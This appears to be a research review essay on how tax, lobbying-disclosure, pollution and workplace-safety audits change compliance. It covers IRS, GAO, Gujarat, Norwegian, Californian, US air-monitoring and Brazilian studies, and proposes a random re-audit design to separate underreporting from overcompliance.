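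The IRS checks most of these claims by mail. It holds the refund and writes to the claimant asking for documents, such as a birth certificate or school records, within 30 days. If the claimant doesn't answer, the IRS sends further notices and after about six months refuses the whole credit. To claim again in a later year, the person has to file an additional form, which some tax software can't submit electronically.

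The IRS chooses these audits based on risk, but which suspicious returns it selects depends partly on chance. Guyton and colleagues used this to compare about 510,000 audited claimants with about 980,000 unaudited ones whose returns looked similarly suspicious. More than 90% of the audited claimants lost the entire credit, but only 20% to 24% of the audits ended with the claimant proving the claim or agreeing that it was wrong. In slightly more than half of the audits, the audit letter never arrived or the claimant did not answer it.

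The National Taxpayer Advocate, the IRS's ombudsman, has reported that many people do not realise they are under audit or do not understand which documents to send. A refused claim is therefore poor evidence that the claimant was ineligible.

In an earlier version of the study, Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2018) estimated that the audits cut the number of people claiming the credit the following year by 33% among the self-employed and 43% among wage earners. Over several years, every 100 audits led to about 33 fewer claims among the self-employed and 68 fewer among wage earners. Refunds fell by a total of about $3,200 per audited self-employed person and $3,800 per audited wage earner, on top of the money the IRS refused in the audit itself.

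Guyton and colleagues describe these people as potentially eligible because similar people the IRS did not audit kept claiming. But the IRS had flagged the unaudited claims as suspicious too, and many of them may also have been wrong. Most of the reduction appears to have been in claims the IRS might have flagged again.

The audits that reached a clear result give a rough estimate of how many people were eligible. In the earlier version, the IRS allowed about 5% to 7% of claims in full, and another 13% to 15% of claimants agreed that they should lose the credit, so about three in ten of the settled cases ended in the claimant's favour. If the unsettled cases were similar, about a quarter of the people who lost the credit were entitled to it. On that assumption, about 11 of every 43 wage earners who stopped claiming would have given up money they were entitled to.

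The true number could be much lower, because people who know they can't prove a claim have little reason to answer the letter. It could also be higher, since someone who has moved or doesn't understand the notice may be eligible. Guyton and colleagues conclude that available data generally can't distinguish fraud from confusion.

The children on the audited returns provide a second clue. In the following year, the chance that the audited person claimed a given child fell by about 25 percentage points. Guyton and colleagues found that children who moved to someone else's return accounted for about a third of this drop among the self-employed and about half among wage earners. In these cases the audit probably corrected a mistake, such as a father claiming a daughter who lives with her mother.

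The other children no longer appeared on any tax return. They were about 16% of the children on the self-employed people's returns and 13% of those on wage earners' returns. Some may never have met the conditions. But where a child did live with a low-earning parent, nobody was now receiving the credit for that child. Lawful claims were most likely to have been lost in these cases.

Some people may also have given up work. Among people with a child under six and a wage job with an employer on record, the chance of having such a job fell by 3 percentage points the year after the audit. Guyton and colleagues suggest that some parents wrongly thought they could no longer get the credit, which made working less worthwhile. Others may have needed the refund to pay for childcare or transport. Either way, true income fell along with reported income, so a comparison of tax returns alone would miss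 part of the harm.

### Audits that lowered reported tax

Not every audit makes people report more. Beer and colleagues (2025) studied about 380,000 self-employed Americans, of whom the IRS had audited about 14,000 by mail and 3,000 in person for the 2014 tax year. They separated audits that began before the person filed the next return from those that began after.

| Type of audit | Began before the next return | Began after the next return |
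|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported tax up 42% | Up 21% |
| By mail | Down 3% in the first year and 6% in the second | Up 26% |

The decline after early mail audits is small, at $71 and then $127, but it also appeared for returns from earlier years. The decline is hard to explain. Early mail audits are impersonal and narrow, but late ones are too, and reported tax rose after those. Beer and colleagues (2025) also found that differences in the issues audited could not account for the gap between early and late audits. They suspect a psychological cause but do not identify one.

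In a survey that Beer and colleagues (2025) cite, most people whom the IRS had audited by mail said they had not been audited, whereas most of those audited in person knew they had. People who don't realize they were audited are unlikely to learn to fear audits from the experience. Mail audits appeal to the tax authority because they are cheaper, costing $564 on average compared with $6,418 for an audit in person, according to Boning and colleagues.

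Corporations can also respond to an audit by reducing the share of their profits they pay in tax. In separate research that DeBacker and colleagues summarise, this share fell for several years after an audit, then returned to its earlier level. A company with a tax department may use an audit to learn which arrangements the IRS challenges and which it lets pass.

A company's tax rate can fall after an audit because it overcomplies less or because it violates the law more. If the company had avoided a lawful deduction because its lawyers were unsure of it, and the audit showed that the IRS accepts such deductions, claiming it reduces overcompliance. If the company instead learned that examiners overlook a certain kind of false claim, and it makes more of those claims, its underpayment grows.

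### The bomb-crater effect

In a laboratory experiment, researchers give each participant an income, ask how much of it they want to declare, and audit some of the declarations at random. Because the researchers know everyone's true income, they can see any shortfall at once, without relying on an examiner.

Several laboratory experiments found that people cheat more right after an audit, including early work by Guala and Mittone and by Mittone alone, which DeBacker and colleagues cite. In an experiment by Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger, evasion rose after an audit and then gradually returned to its previous level. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that a second bomb is very unlikely to land in the crater left by the first.

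Suppose a participant can save $300 in tax by hiding some income, but must pay the tax and a $600 fine if an audit follows. With an audit probability of *p*, the expected gain from cheating is

300 × (1 − *p*) − 600 × *p* = 300 − 900*p*

If the true chance of an audit is 40% in every round, cheating loses $60 on average, and a participant who understands this will be honest. A participant who has just been audited and thinks the chance of another audit is only 10% expects to gain $210 by cheating. This is the opposite of overreaction, because the participant now complies less than a correct estimate of the risk would justify.

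Kastlunger and colleagues concluded that such mistaken beliefs caused most of the effect. Maciejovsky and colleagues also considered "loss repair", in which people who have just paid a fine cheat to win the money back. Only the first explanation can apply to honest participants, who have no loss to repair after passing an audit but can still believe that the next one is far away.

Loss repair probably doesn't explain why the self-employed Americans who passed an ordinary audit then reported 15% less income, because they had no additional tax to recover. The bomb-crater effect doesn't fit well either, because the gap in reported income had grown to 21% after three years, when the feeling of having just been audited should have faded.

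Outside the laboratory, taxpayers may be right to believe that auditors won't return soon. A tax authority with few examiners could sensibly decide not to re-audit someone soon after finding no errors in their return. A taxpayer who relies on this may be breaking the law but is not misjudging the risk of another audit.

In the random American audits, reported income rose in the first two years, the opposite of the laboratory pattern. One likely reason is that a real audit can correct people's misunderstandings of the rules and gives the authority a rough idea of what they earn. An experimental audit usually does neither, because the rules are simple and participants receive a fresh income in every round. Participants also play for small sums, and they may treat cheating as a legitimate move in a game.

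The main limitation of the usual laboratory experiment for studying overcompliance is that it gives participants no reason to overcomply. They know their income exactly, so they have no reason to declare more than they received, and they have no doubtful deductions to give up. Experimenters could add deductions with unclear rules and record which claims the rules in fact allowed. They could then measure, after a random audit, both the improper claims participants made and the lawful claims they had become too cautious to make.

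## Lobbying firms: random audits combined with a model of beliefs

Tax records show what people reported after an audit, but not what they feared. Antill and Kalmenovitz try to measure that fear by studying audits that involve both a Washington lobbying firm and its client. If the firm misjudges how the client feels about the audit, the mistake should affect the firm's price and whether the client stays.

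### How the audits work

Lobbying firms must file a report with Congress every quarter for each client. Each report lists what the client paid, who did the lobbying, the issues they covered and which parts of government they contacted. Since 2008, the GAO has had to check a random sample of these reports, usually about 100, each year.

The auditors tell the firm that they chose its report at random and ask for supporting documents, such as invoices and emails. They then meet with the firm to discuss what they found. A firm that made a mistake normally files a corrected form, although the GAO can refer suspicious cases to the Justice Department. The GAO's annual report names every audited firm and client but doesn't give the result of each audit, so outsiders learn only which firms and clients were randomly selected.

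In a January 2024 working paper, Antill and Kalmenovitz matched 1,307 of these audits from 2008 to 2020 to a database of lobbying reports. (They give the total number of audits as 1,307 in the main text but 1,322 in the appendix.) The data cover 60,829 pairs of firms and clients, and a pair had about a 0.6% chance of an audit in a given year.

The study compared each audited client with other clients of the same firm that had the same number of reports filed that year, because the GAO selects reports at random and a client with more reports is more likely to be audited. The price the client paid, the length of its relationship with the firm and the number of lobbyists on its account did not predict which clients the GAO audited, as expected if the draw was random.

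### What prices and departures reveal about beliefs

A firm might cut its price after an audit because clients dislike audits, or only because it thinks they do. An invented example shows how a second outcome, whether the client stays, can distinguish these explanations.

Suppose it costs a firm $20,000 to serve a client. If the firm charges *p* thousand dollars, the client stays with probability (180 − *p*)/100. The firm's expected profit, in thousands of dollars, is

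(*p* − 20) × (180 − *p*)/100

which is highest at a price of $100,000, where the client has an 80% chance of staying. An audit that makes the service worth $20,000 less to the client changes the 180 to 160. The firm sets its price using the number it believes, but the client decides using the true one.

| True change in the service's value to the client | Change the firm believes in | Price | Chance the client stays |
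|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | No audit | $100,000 | 80% |
| −$20,000 | −$20,000 | $90,000 | 70% |
| +$20,000 | +$20,000 | $110,000 | 90% |
| None | −$20,000 | $90,000 | 90% |
| None | +$20,000 | $110,000 | 70% |

The price falls to $90,000 whether clients really dislike the audit or the firm only believes they do. More clients leave despite the discount if they really dislike the audit, while more stay because of the discount if the audit doesn't bother them.

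The full model has the same logic but runs over many periods. Each period, the client compares staying with an outside alternative, *ω*, which varies at random and which the firm can't see. The client stays if

*ω* < *v* + *a*<sub>C</sub> − *δp* + *βV*

Here *v* is the benefit of the lobbying in one period, *a*<sub>C</sub> is the change the client feels after an audit, *δ* is the client's sensitivity to price, and *βV* is the discounted value of remaining a client in later periods. The firm chooses the price that maximises

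(*p* − *c* + *βV*<sub>L</sub>) × Pr(client stays)

where *c* is its cost and *V*<sub>L</sub> is the value it puts on future business with the client. It works out the probability using its own belief about the audit, *a*<sub>L</sub>, instead of *a*<sub>C</sub>. Each side is certain that it is right and that the other side agrees, and the model doesn't allow the firm to learn from experience.

### What happened after the audits

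The table gives two estimates for each effect on retention and price. The second adds controls for the client's industry and the age of the relationship.

| Effect of an audit | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Client still with the firm | +2.8 or +2.1 percentage points | +4.4 or +3.6 percentage points |
| Quarterly price, among clients that stayed | −$1,400 or −$1,970 (3.2% or 4.5%) | −$3,470 or −$3,700 (8.0% or 8.5%) |
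| Number of lobbyists on the account | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Number of federal agencies contacted | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Prices fell and retention rose, which is the pattern for a firm that wrongly thinks its client dislikes audits. (The paper's introduction pairs the one-year price effect with a 5.6% to 6.8% rise in retention, but that rise is the two-year figure.)

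The evidence is stronger for retention than for prices. The one-year retention estimates are more than three times their standard errors, while the price estimates are about twice theirs or less. The $1,400 estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### From a small discount to a large fear

Antill and Kalmenovitz then fitted *a*<sub>C</sub> and *a*<sub>L</sub> so that the model would reproduce the one-year effects of $1,970 and 2.1 points. They estimate that the client loses 1.3% of its per-period benefit from lobbying when there is an audit, but that the firm thinks the loss is 21.6%.

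The 1.3% is estimated from client retention. In the model, a lasting discount of $1,970 would raise retention by 4 to 5 percentage points if clients didn't mind the audit. Retention rose by only about half that, so clients must mind the audit a little.

The 21.6% comes from the discount and reflects a strong fear of losing audited clients. The published estimates imply that the firm expects an audited client's annual chance of staying to fall from 82% to about 53%, even with the discount. The actual chance rises to about 84%.

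A firm with so much to lose would cut its price by only $1,970 because the fear affects the price in two opposite ways. A firm that thinks its client is unhappy wants to charge less to keep the client. But if it expects the client to leave soon anyway, it has less future business to protect and more reason to charge what it can now. These effects largely cancel out, so even a severe fear produces a small discount.

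This makes the 21.6% very sensitive to the size of the discount. If the model had to match the other estimate, $1,400, the feared loss would be only about 12%. Raising the $1,970 by one standard error gives a feared loss of roughly 34%, and lowering it by one gives roughly 7%. The standard error reported for the firm's belief is equivalent to less than a tenth of a percentage point, which looks far too small.

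The existence of a gap between the two beliefs is more certain than its size. Even if audits had no effect on retention, the client's loss would be only about 2.6%. For clients to share the firm's view, retention would have to drop by nearly 30 points, and no drop close to that size occurred. All of this assumes, however, that the firm cut its price because it was worried about the client's reaction.

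The lack of learning is harder to accept, because large lobbying firms are randomly selected for audit repeatedly. The latest sample, described in GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), included four reports from one firm, BGR Government Affairs. If a firm expected to lose almost half its audited clients each year but lost only about one in six, it should eventually notice the difference. If mistaken beliefs cause the discounts, firms should offer smaller discounts after their second or third audit than after their first.

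The discount also grew in the second year, when a firm whose client had stayed should have been less worried. Publication dates might explain this. For example, the GAO published the names from its 2014 audits in March 2015, near the end of the period Antill and Kalmenovitz use to measure the one-year effect. If firms worry most about their clients appearing on a public list, much of the reaction would come later. Some clients may also have seemed indifferent partly because they knew little about the audit before then.

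### A market without overreaction

The model can also simulate a market in which lobbying firms know how clients really feel. Antill and Kalmenovitz suggest that the GAO might achieve this by briefing both sides after an audit. In the simulation, prices after an audit are 1.7% higher than with overreaction. Audited clients are worse off by 9.4%, but the value firms put on the relationship more than triples.

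Prices before an audit are 0.4% lower, because firms have more to gain from keeping a client when they no longer fear an audit. The combined value of the relationship to firm and client, before any audit, rises by 6.4%. Abolishing the audits would raise it by 7.4%, while making them ten times as frequent would lower it by 29.4%. These figures exclude the benefits of more accurate disclosure, which is the purpose of the audits.

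The figures also exaggerate the damage, because the firm's future business is valued using its mistaken belief about how soon the client will leave. By that measure, an audit destroys 72% of the relationship's value to the firm, but most of this expected loss never happens.

If the model instead uses the client's actual behaviour, the firm's expected profit from an audited client is slightly higher after the audit than before. The discount cuts the firm's profit margin by about 6%, but the client stays long enough to make up for it. Most of the 6.4% gain consists of firms no longer fearing something that doesn't happen, though overreaction may still do harm, for instance by keeping clients with firms that suit them less well.

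### Other reasons for a lower price and a longer stay

Economists expect a lower price and more sales whenever a seller becomes more eager to sell, for any reason. In the invented example, suppose the audit changed nobody's beliefs but cut the cost of serving the client from $20,000 to zero. The best price would again be $90,000, and the client would again stay 90% of the time. The numbers would also be the same if the client used the audit as an excuse to demand $10,000 off and the firm gave in.

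Antill and Kalmenovitz ran three sets of placebo tests, which look for changes where their explanation predicts none.

- The number of lobbyists and agencies did not change, so clients do not seem to be paying less because they are buying less. The reports don't record hours, however, so each lobbyist might be doing less work.
- Audited clients did not get discounts from other lobbying firms they had hired. If the audit had put the client in financial trouble, it would probably have asked all its firms for a lower price.
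- The audited firm's other clients did not get discounts either. This counts against damage to the firm's general reputation, or a change in its costs that affects all its work.

None of these tests addresses bargaining between the audited firm and the audited client. A client who had to help find old invoices could reasonably ask the firm for something in return, and would have no reason to ask its other lobbying firms for the same. If the firm agreed because it believed the client's empty threat to leave, that would still be an overreaction, but if it was fairly compensating the client for the trouble, or would otherwise have lost the client, it judged the situation correctly.

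Researchers could measure the mistake directly by surveying audited firms about how likely each client is to leave, then recording which clients do. Antill and Kalmenovitz interviewed four audited lobbyists about how the audits work, but they estimated beliefs entirely from prices and retention.

Another problem is that prices exist only for clients who stay. Suppose 83 of every 100 clients would stay without an audit and 85 stay with one. If the two extra clients are small accounts, the average price falls even though nobody got a discount. But to lower the average by $1,970, those two would each have to pay about $80,000 less than the others, and the average price in this comparison is only about $44,000. Retention could explain the whole drop only if the audit changed which clients leave as well as how many.

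The audit also checks the "price" itself, because it comes from the income the firm reports to Congress. If a law firm had been including a client's ordinary legal bills in its reported lobbying income and the auditors pointed out the mistake, the firm would correct the excess and its reported income would fall, although the client was paying the same as before. But a firm that learned such a rule would presumably apply it to all its clients, and reported income from the others did not fall. Large errors in reported income also seem rare. In the 2025 audits, the GAO found a difference of $10,000 or more in only about 2% of the reports whose income or expenses the firm could document.

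Retention has a similar weakness, since a client counts as retained if the firm keeps filing reports for it. In its 2025 audits, the GAO also left out reports that showed no lobbying or less than $5,000 in income or expenses. If it did the same in earlier years, the unaudited group includes nearly dormant accounts that could not have been audited and were likely to end soon. This would make audits appear to improve retention more than they did. It wouldn't explain the lower prices, and the model still has a large gap between firms' fears and clients' actual feelings even if audits have no effect on retention.

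### Whether the reports became more accurate

The study's main limit is that it measures overreaction only in pricing. It doesn't show whether audited firms filed more accurate reports afterwards, so readers can't use it to compare the cost of the audits with any genuine compliance gain.

The GAO's annual reports contain some evidence on accuracy. Firms amended nine of the 101 quarterly reports in the 2025 sample after the GAO contacted them, including three before the auditors had held an interview. The GAO also checked 160 reports of political contributions and found 14 with something missing, and the lobbyists then amended all 14. These corrections are real, but they were made to the audited reports, not later ones.

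The table shows compliance rates for several years. The 2021 figures on income and former jobs come from Roll Call's *GAO most lobbyists follow disclosure rules but some leave out details* (2022), and those for 2023 come from State and Federal Communications' *GAO’s Report on Lobbying Compliance for 2023*. The 2024 figures come from GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025), and the rest come from the 2026 report.

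| Year of review | Reports with documents supporting income or expenses | Reports that may have omitted a lobbyist's former government job | Contribution reports with something missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | More than 90% | 35% | 6% |
| 2023 | 97% | 23% | 7% |
| 2024 | 93% | 21% | 5% |
| 2025 | 94% | 22% | 7% |

Omitting former jobs seems to have become less common since 2021, but the GAO found no statistically significant difference between the 2025 rate and those of earlier years. Each sample has only about 100 quarterly reports, so the margin of error is around 10 percentage points. Meanwhile, firms were less likely in 2025 than in 2017 or 2018 to have documents confirming that they had lobbied the House or the Senate.

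Even a clear trend would be weak evidence of the audits' effect. The 2025 sample came from more than 71,000 quarterly reports, so a change in how audited firms behave would hardly affect the overall rate. The audits might also make unaudited firms more careful, but the lottery covers the whole country every year, so there is no group of firms outside it for comparison.

The rates also don't measure violations directly. The law doesn't require lobbyists to keep supporting documents, although official guidance recommends it, so a firm without them may have filed an accurate report. And the GAO doesn't check whether firms left out some of their lobbying or failed to register at all, which are probably the more serious shortfalls.

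Firms that break the rules have recently had little reason to fear prosecution. A violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $200,000 or a prison sentence, but federal prosecutors reported no civil or criminal actions under the lobbying law in 2025. Between 2015 and 2024, Congress referred 3,566 cases of missing quarterly reports to the Justice Department, and about 63% were unresolved when the GAO reviewed them. These cases involve firms that didn't file, so they are weak evidence of what happens to a firm that passes an audit with a few errors. But they make it less likely that fear of prosecution explains the discounts.

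The GAO has also produced some evidence of excess reporting, apparently by accident. In 2025 it found that it had been too strict in earlier years, when it expected firms to document every lobbyist named in a report, including lobbyists who the firm said had done no relevant work that quarter. Once it excluded them, the share of 2024 reports with full documentation for individual lobbyists rose from 73% to 84%.

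At least one report in ten therefore seems to have listed someone who didn't need to be listed. Five of the 100 reports also listed federal agencies although the firm said it had not lobbied any that quarter. Firms may have included the extra names and agencies as a precaution or copied them from the previous quarter's report. The GAO's revised method does not count these extra entries as failures, so its compliance rates measure only one of the two kinds of error.

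Re-audits could track both, but the lottery rarely picks the same firm and client twice (the chance is about 0.08%). Large firms do get audited again, with different clients, so the GAO could compare errors by firms it had audited before with errors by similar firms audited for the first time.

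## Factories and workplaces: random inspections with independent measurement

The GAO can compare a lobbying report with a firm's invoices, but it has no independent record of the lobbying itself. At a factory, outsiders can sample the smoke and wastewater. Several studies of inspections and monitoring use independent measurements like these, which can show whether firms changed what they do or only what they report.

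### Auditors with a reason to lie

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times to measure pollution and report to the factory and the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) suspected that many auditors skipped the measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000.

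Together with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants again at the same places. These "back-checks" covered a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
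- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers back-checked some of these plants too, without warning the auditors or giving the results to the regulator. The table compares the auditors' readings with the back-check readings for particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys at these plants.

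| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

Most plants were breaking the law, but the auditors had apparently made up figures just under the limit, which attract less attention than very low ones. Someone who had only the auditors' reports might therefore conclude that most plants had cleaned up just as far as the law required, as the simplest economic model of enforcement predicts.

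The auditors' reports left out some overcompliance as well as a great many violations. Duflo and colleagues found more very low readings in the back-checks than in the reports, perhaps because inventing a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one.

Under the new system, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit fell from about 29% to 5% across all pollutants. The same audit firms reported differently depending on which system a plant was in, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the new system. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

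### Reports got worse while pollution fell

Over the two years, auditors reported 83% of readings as within the limit at plants in the old system, but only about 68% at plants in the new one. When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, however, plants in the new system were polluting 0.21 standard deviations less on average. A regulator who relied on the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had made pollution worse.

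The share of readings that were truly within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Pollution could fall without much change in compliance because many plants were so far over the limit. In back-checks of plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere, oxygen-depleting waste averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. Water pollutants fell by 0.30 standard deviations on average, which for this pollutant would be about 61 milligrams per litre. A typical plant could therefore cut its discharge by a third and still be at more than four times the limit, so a count of violations would not show the improvement.

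The reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The estimated effect was close to zero up to the 75th percentile of pollution, but exceeded half a standard deviation at the 95th. The estimates for individual percentiles are imprecise, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the average effect. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them, because the plants with those readings had records of violations and other samples taken there were also very dirty.

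Unlike the American paper mills, plants already within their limits showed no sign of cutting pollution further. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases when the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when a reading was above ten times the limit. A plant just under the limit had little to fear from a small accidental violation, so it had little reason to keep a safety margin. The plants that responded were those with the most to lose from an honest report, so there is also little reason to suspect that they overreacted.

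### More inspections, little more compliance

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the same researchers tested whether more frequent inspections would help. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at a random group of plants in Gujarat. J-PAL's project summary of the same name puts the sample at 960 plants, of which 481 received the additional inspections. The programme guaranteed each of these plants a visit in the first quarter of the year and gave it a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average.

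Compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the plants were chosen. The additional inspections went to plants at random, whereas the regulator normally uses its discretion to target the plants it expects to be dirtiest. Half of the plants usually received fewer than one inspection a year, while the worst might receive ten. Inspectors making random visits therefore found fewer extreme violators, which are the plants that risk severe penalties.

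Duflo and colleagues estimated the value of this discretion by fitting a model to the experiment and simulating other ways of choosing which plants to inspect. In the simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

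An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters, and an inspection leads an extreme polluter to cut its pollution by 30 units and any other plant by 1 unit. Ten random inspections reach one extreme polluter on average, so they reduce pollution by an average of 30 + 9 = 39 units. If the regulator instead inspects the ten plants it guesses are the worst, and four of them are extreme polluters, pollution falls by 120 + 6 = 126 units, more than three times as much.

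The small effect of the random inspections therefore reflects what an additional visit does at a typical plant, not whether inspections work at all. The effect of an additional visit is relevant to overcompliance because if managers feared inspectors whatever their plant's record, doubling the visits should have produced a broad response. However, a compliance rate doesn't capture further cuts by plants already within the limit, so the slight rise in compliance doesn't rule out some overcompliance.

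### Announcing audits and carrying them out

Plants in the Gujarat inspection experiment faced both a higher risk of inspection and more actual visits. Telle estimated the effects of risk and visits separately in the Norwegian experiment. Telling firms to expect more frequent audits had no effect on their compliance, but being audited substantially raised later compliance.

This is hard to explain if firms respond mainly to their calculated risk of a penalty, since the announcement raised that risk too. Perhaps managers disbelieved or ignored the announcement. An audit is harder to ignore, and the inspector can point out violations that the firm didn't know about. An audit might also frighten the firm into thinking that another inspection is more likely than it is. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from fear. It was also small, so it could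 have missed a modest effect of the announcement.

In Telle's earlier, non-experimental study, a higher probability of inspection went with fewer violations but higher emissions, which shows why it helps to measure both. Telle considers whether incentives created by the regulator's own policy could explain this pattern.

Shrinking overcompliance could produce such a result. Suppose two plants each have an emissions limit of 100. One cuts its emissions from 110 to 95 while the other raises its emissions from 50 to 75. Violations fall from one to zero, but total emissions rise from 160 to 170. Without random assignment, the pattern may also reflect which plants the regulator chose to inspect.

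### Fewer injuries, and at what cost

In the California study described earlier, random safety inspections reduced injuries and workers' compensation costs. HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs* reports that the injury data came from the workers' compensation system. Injured workers have a financial reason to file a claim, so an employer has less control over these figures than over its own safety records, though it can still discourage claims.

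Comparing the two results gives a rough check on whether employers were hiding injuries. Costs fell by 26% and injuries by 9%, so the average cost per injury fell by about 19%. Minor injuries are easier to hide than serious ones, so widespread hiding should have raised the average cost of the injuries still reported. The drop fits better with a real improvement, especially in serious injuries. This evidence isn't conclusive, because both estimates are uncertain and employers may also have fought expensive claims harder.

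Injuries can also fall because employers withdraw from dangerous work. A factory that shuts its most dangerous production line will have fewer injuries, but it may also have fewer workers and lower sales. Levine told Congress that the study found no reduction in employment, wages, sales or credit ratings, and no damage to employers' ability to stay in business. Inspections are therefore unlikely to have reduced injuries mainly by causing employers to close or shrink.

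These measures are too imprecise to detect smaller amounts of wasteful spending. Suppose an inspection leads a company with $10 million in sales to spend $10,000 a year on machine guards and $20,000 on additional paperwork. The guards prevent injuries that would have cost $25,000, and the paperwork prevents none. The company has spent $30,000 to save $25,000, even though the guards alone were worth their cost. A study would find fewer injuries and probably no change in jobs or sales, since the wasted $20,000 is only 0.2% of the company's sales. To detect the waste, researchers would need to know what each precaution cost and achieved.

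Levine also told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. Lower compensation costs are a benefit, but they leave employers better off only if the savings exceed what the employers spent on safety. Outcomes such as employment and credit ratings can't show whether the savings were that large.

For the audit experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits of lower pollution at about $7,300 per plant and the costs of the reform at about $1,300. The estimate relies on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does, and equipment is the only clean-up cost it includes. Still, costs would have to be more than five times higher to cancel out the estimated benefits. The clean-up was concentrated at plants with very high pollution, so little of the spending is likely to have gone on overcompliance.

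### Cleaner air on monitored days

Even an independent measurement can mislead if the polluter knows when it will happen. Plants in Gujarat scheduled the auditors' visits in advance, so they could run their pollution controls or reduce the load on their boilers for the day, whereas the back-checks were unannounced.

American air monitoring has a similar weakness. Some monitors run every day, but others typically run once every three, six or 12 days on a predictable schedule, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Office of Inspector General (2025), which evaluated whether such schedules lead to underreported pollution. Local governments have a stake in the readings because the EPA uses them to judge whether an area meets national air quality standards.

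In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that the air was significantly dirtier on days when monitors that ran once every six days were off. Weekly routines, such as lighter traffic on Sundays, can't easily explain the difference, because a six-day cycle covers every day of the week equally over six weeks. Zou attributes the gap to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially in periods of high pollution, when a city was at greater risk of violating the standard.

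Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. The gaps were largest in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest. According to an American Economic Association summary, these areas were also closely associated with mining and wood product manufacturing.

This behaviour can make a violation look like overcompliance. Suppose the limit for average pollution is 90, and an area's pollution is 100 on five days out of six and 80 on the sixth, when the monitor runs. The monitored average is 80, which is within the limit, but the true average is about 97. If the area responded to a penalty elsewhere by cutting pollution to 70 on monitored days only, the monitored average would fall by 10 but the true average would fall by less than 2.

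Satellites avoid the problem because they also collect data on days when the monitor is off. Running monitors on randomly chosen days would also help if nobody knew the dates in advance. Random scheduling would not be enough, however, if local officials could switch a monitor off when they expected bad air. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a statistical test for that tactic based on when monitors shut down.

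## How to design an audit programme that separates the effects

None of the programmes described so far shows how shortfall and excess each changed after an audit. IRS examiners recorded both kinds of error, but only on the returns they first audited. The GAO's random sample almost never includes the same lobbying firm and client twice. To measure both changes, an authority would have to audit people at random, audit a random share of them again later, and compare that group with people it had not audited before. A tax authority is the easiest example because it can express both errors in dollars.

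### Two groups drawn by lot

The authority lists everyone the rule applies to, randomly selects two groups of equal size from the list, and audits only one of them. Because the selection is random, neither the authority's suspicions nor an unusually bad year can explain a later difference between the groups.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes how Denmark's tax authority thoroughly audited half of a group of more than 40,000 people and deliberately left the rest unaudited.

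Leaving one group unaudited means ignoring suspicious returns, which some authorities won't accept. These authorities can instead let ordinary risk-based audits continue in both groups under the same rules. The comparison then measures what a random audit adds to normal enforcement.

The researchers have to keep everyone in the group the lottery put them in, including people who never answer the audit letter and businesses that close. If an audit frightened one business in ten into shutting down and the researchers dropped those businesses from the comparison, they would lose the strongest reactions to the audit.

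### Re-audits at equal odds

A year or more later, the authority randomly selects people from both groups for re-audit. (For the unaudited group this is a first audit, but the examiners do the same work.) Without these audits, the authority would have only people's own reports, which don't separate the shortfall from the excess.

Both groups need the same chance of a re-audit. If the audited group faced a higher chance, its members would have good reason to be more careful, so their caution would not be overreaction. Nobody should learn of a re-audit until the period it covers is over, or people will improve their compliance just for that period, much as American cities apparently cut pollution on days when their air monitors ran.

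Brazil has come close to this design. Since 2003 its federal comptroller has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spend federal money. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, 272 of them more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared municipalities drawn in the same lottery, adjusting for differences between states. Those that had been audited before had 7.9% fewer acts of corruption than those being audited for the first time.

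Acts of mismanagement, such as badly completed forms or badly stored food, did not detectably change. Cosmetic compliance would probably have done the opposite, improving paperwork without reducing corruption. Avis and colleagues also tested whether mayors had learned to hide corruption better and found no evidence that they had.

The Brazilian programme has two weaknesses as a way to measure these effects. First, a municipality that has just had an audit is excluded from the next three to 12 lotteries, depending on the year, so its mayor knows that no auditor is coming for a while. Second, the auditors record only irregularities, so the data would not show a mayor who had become too nervous to spend money on a lawful school.

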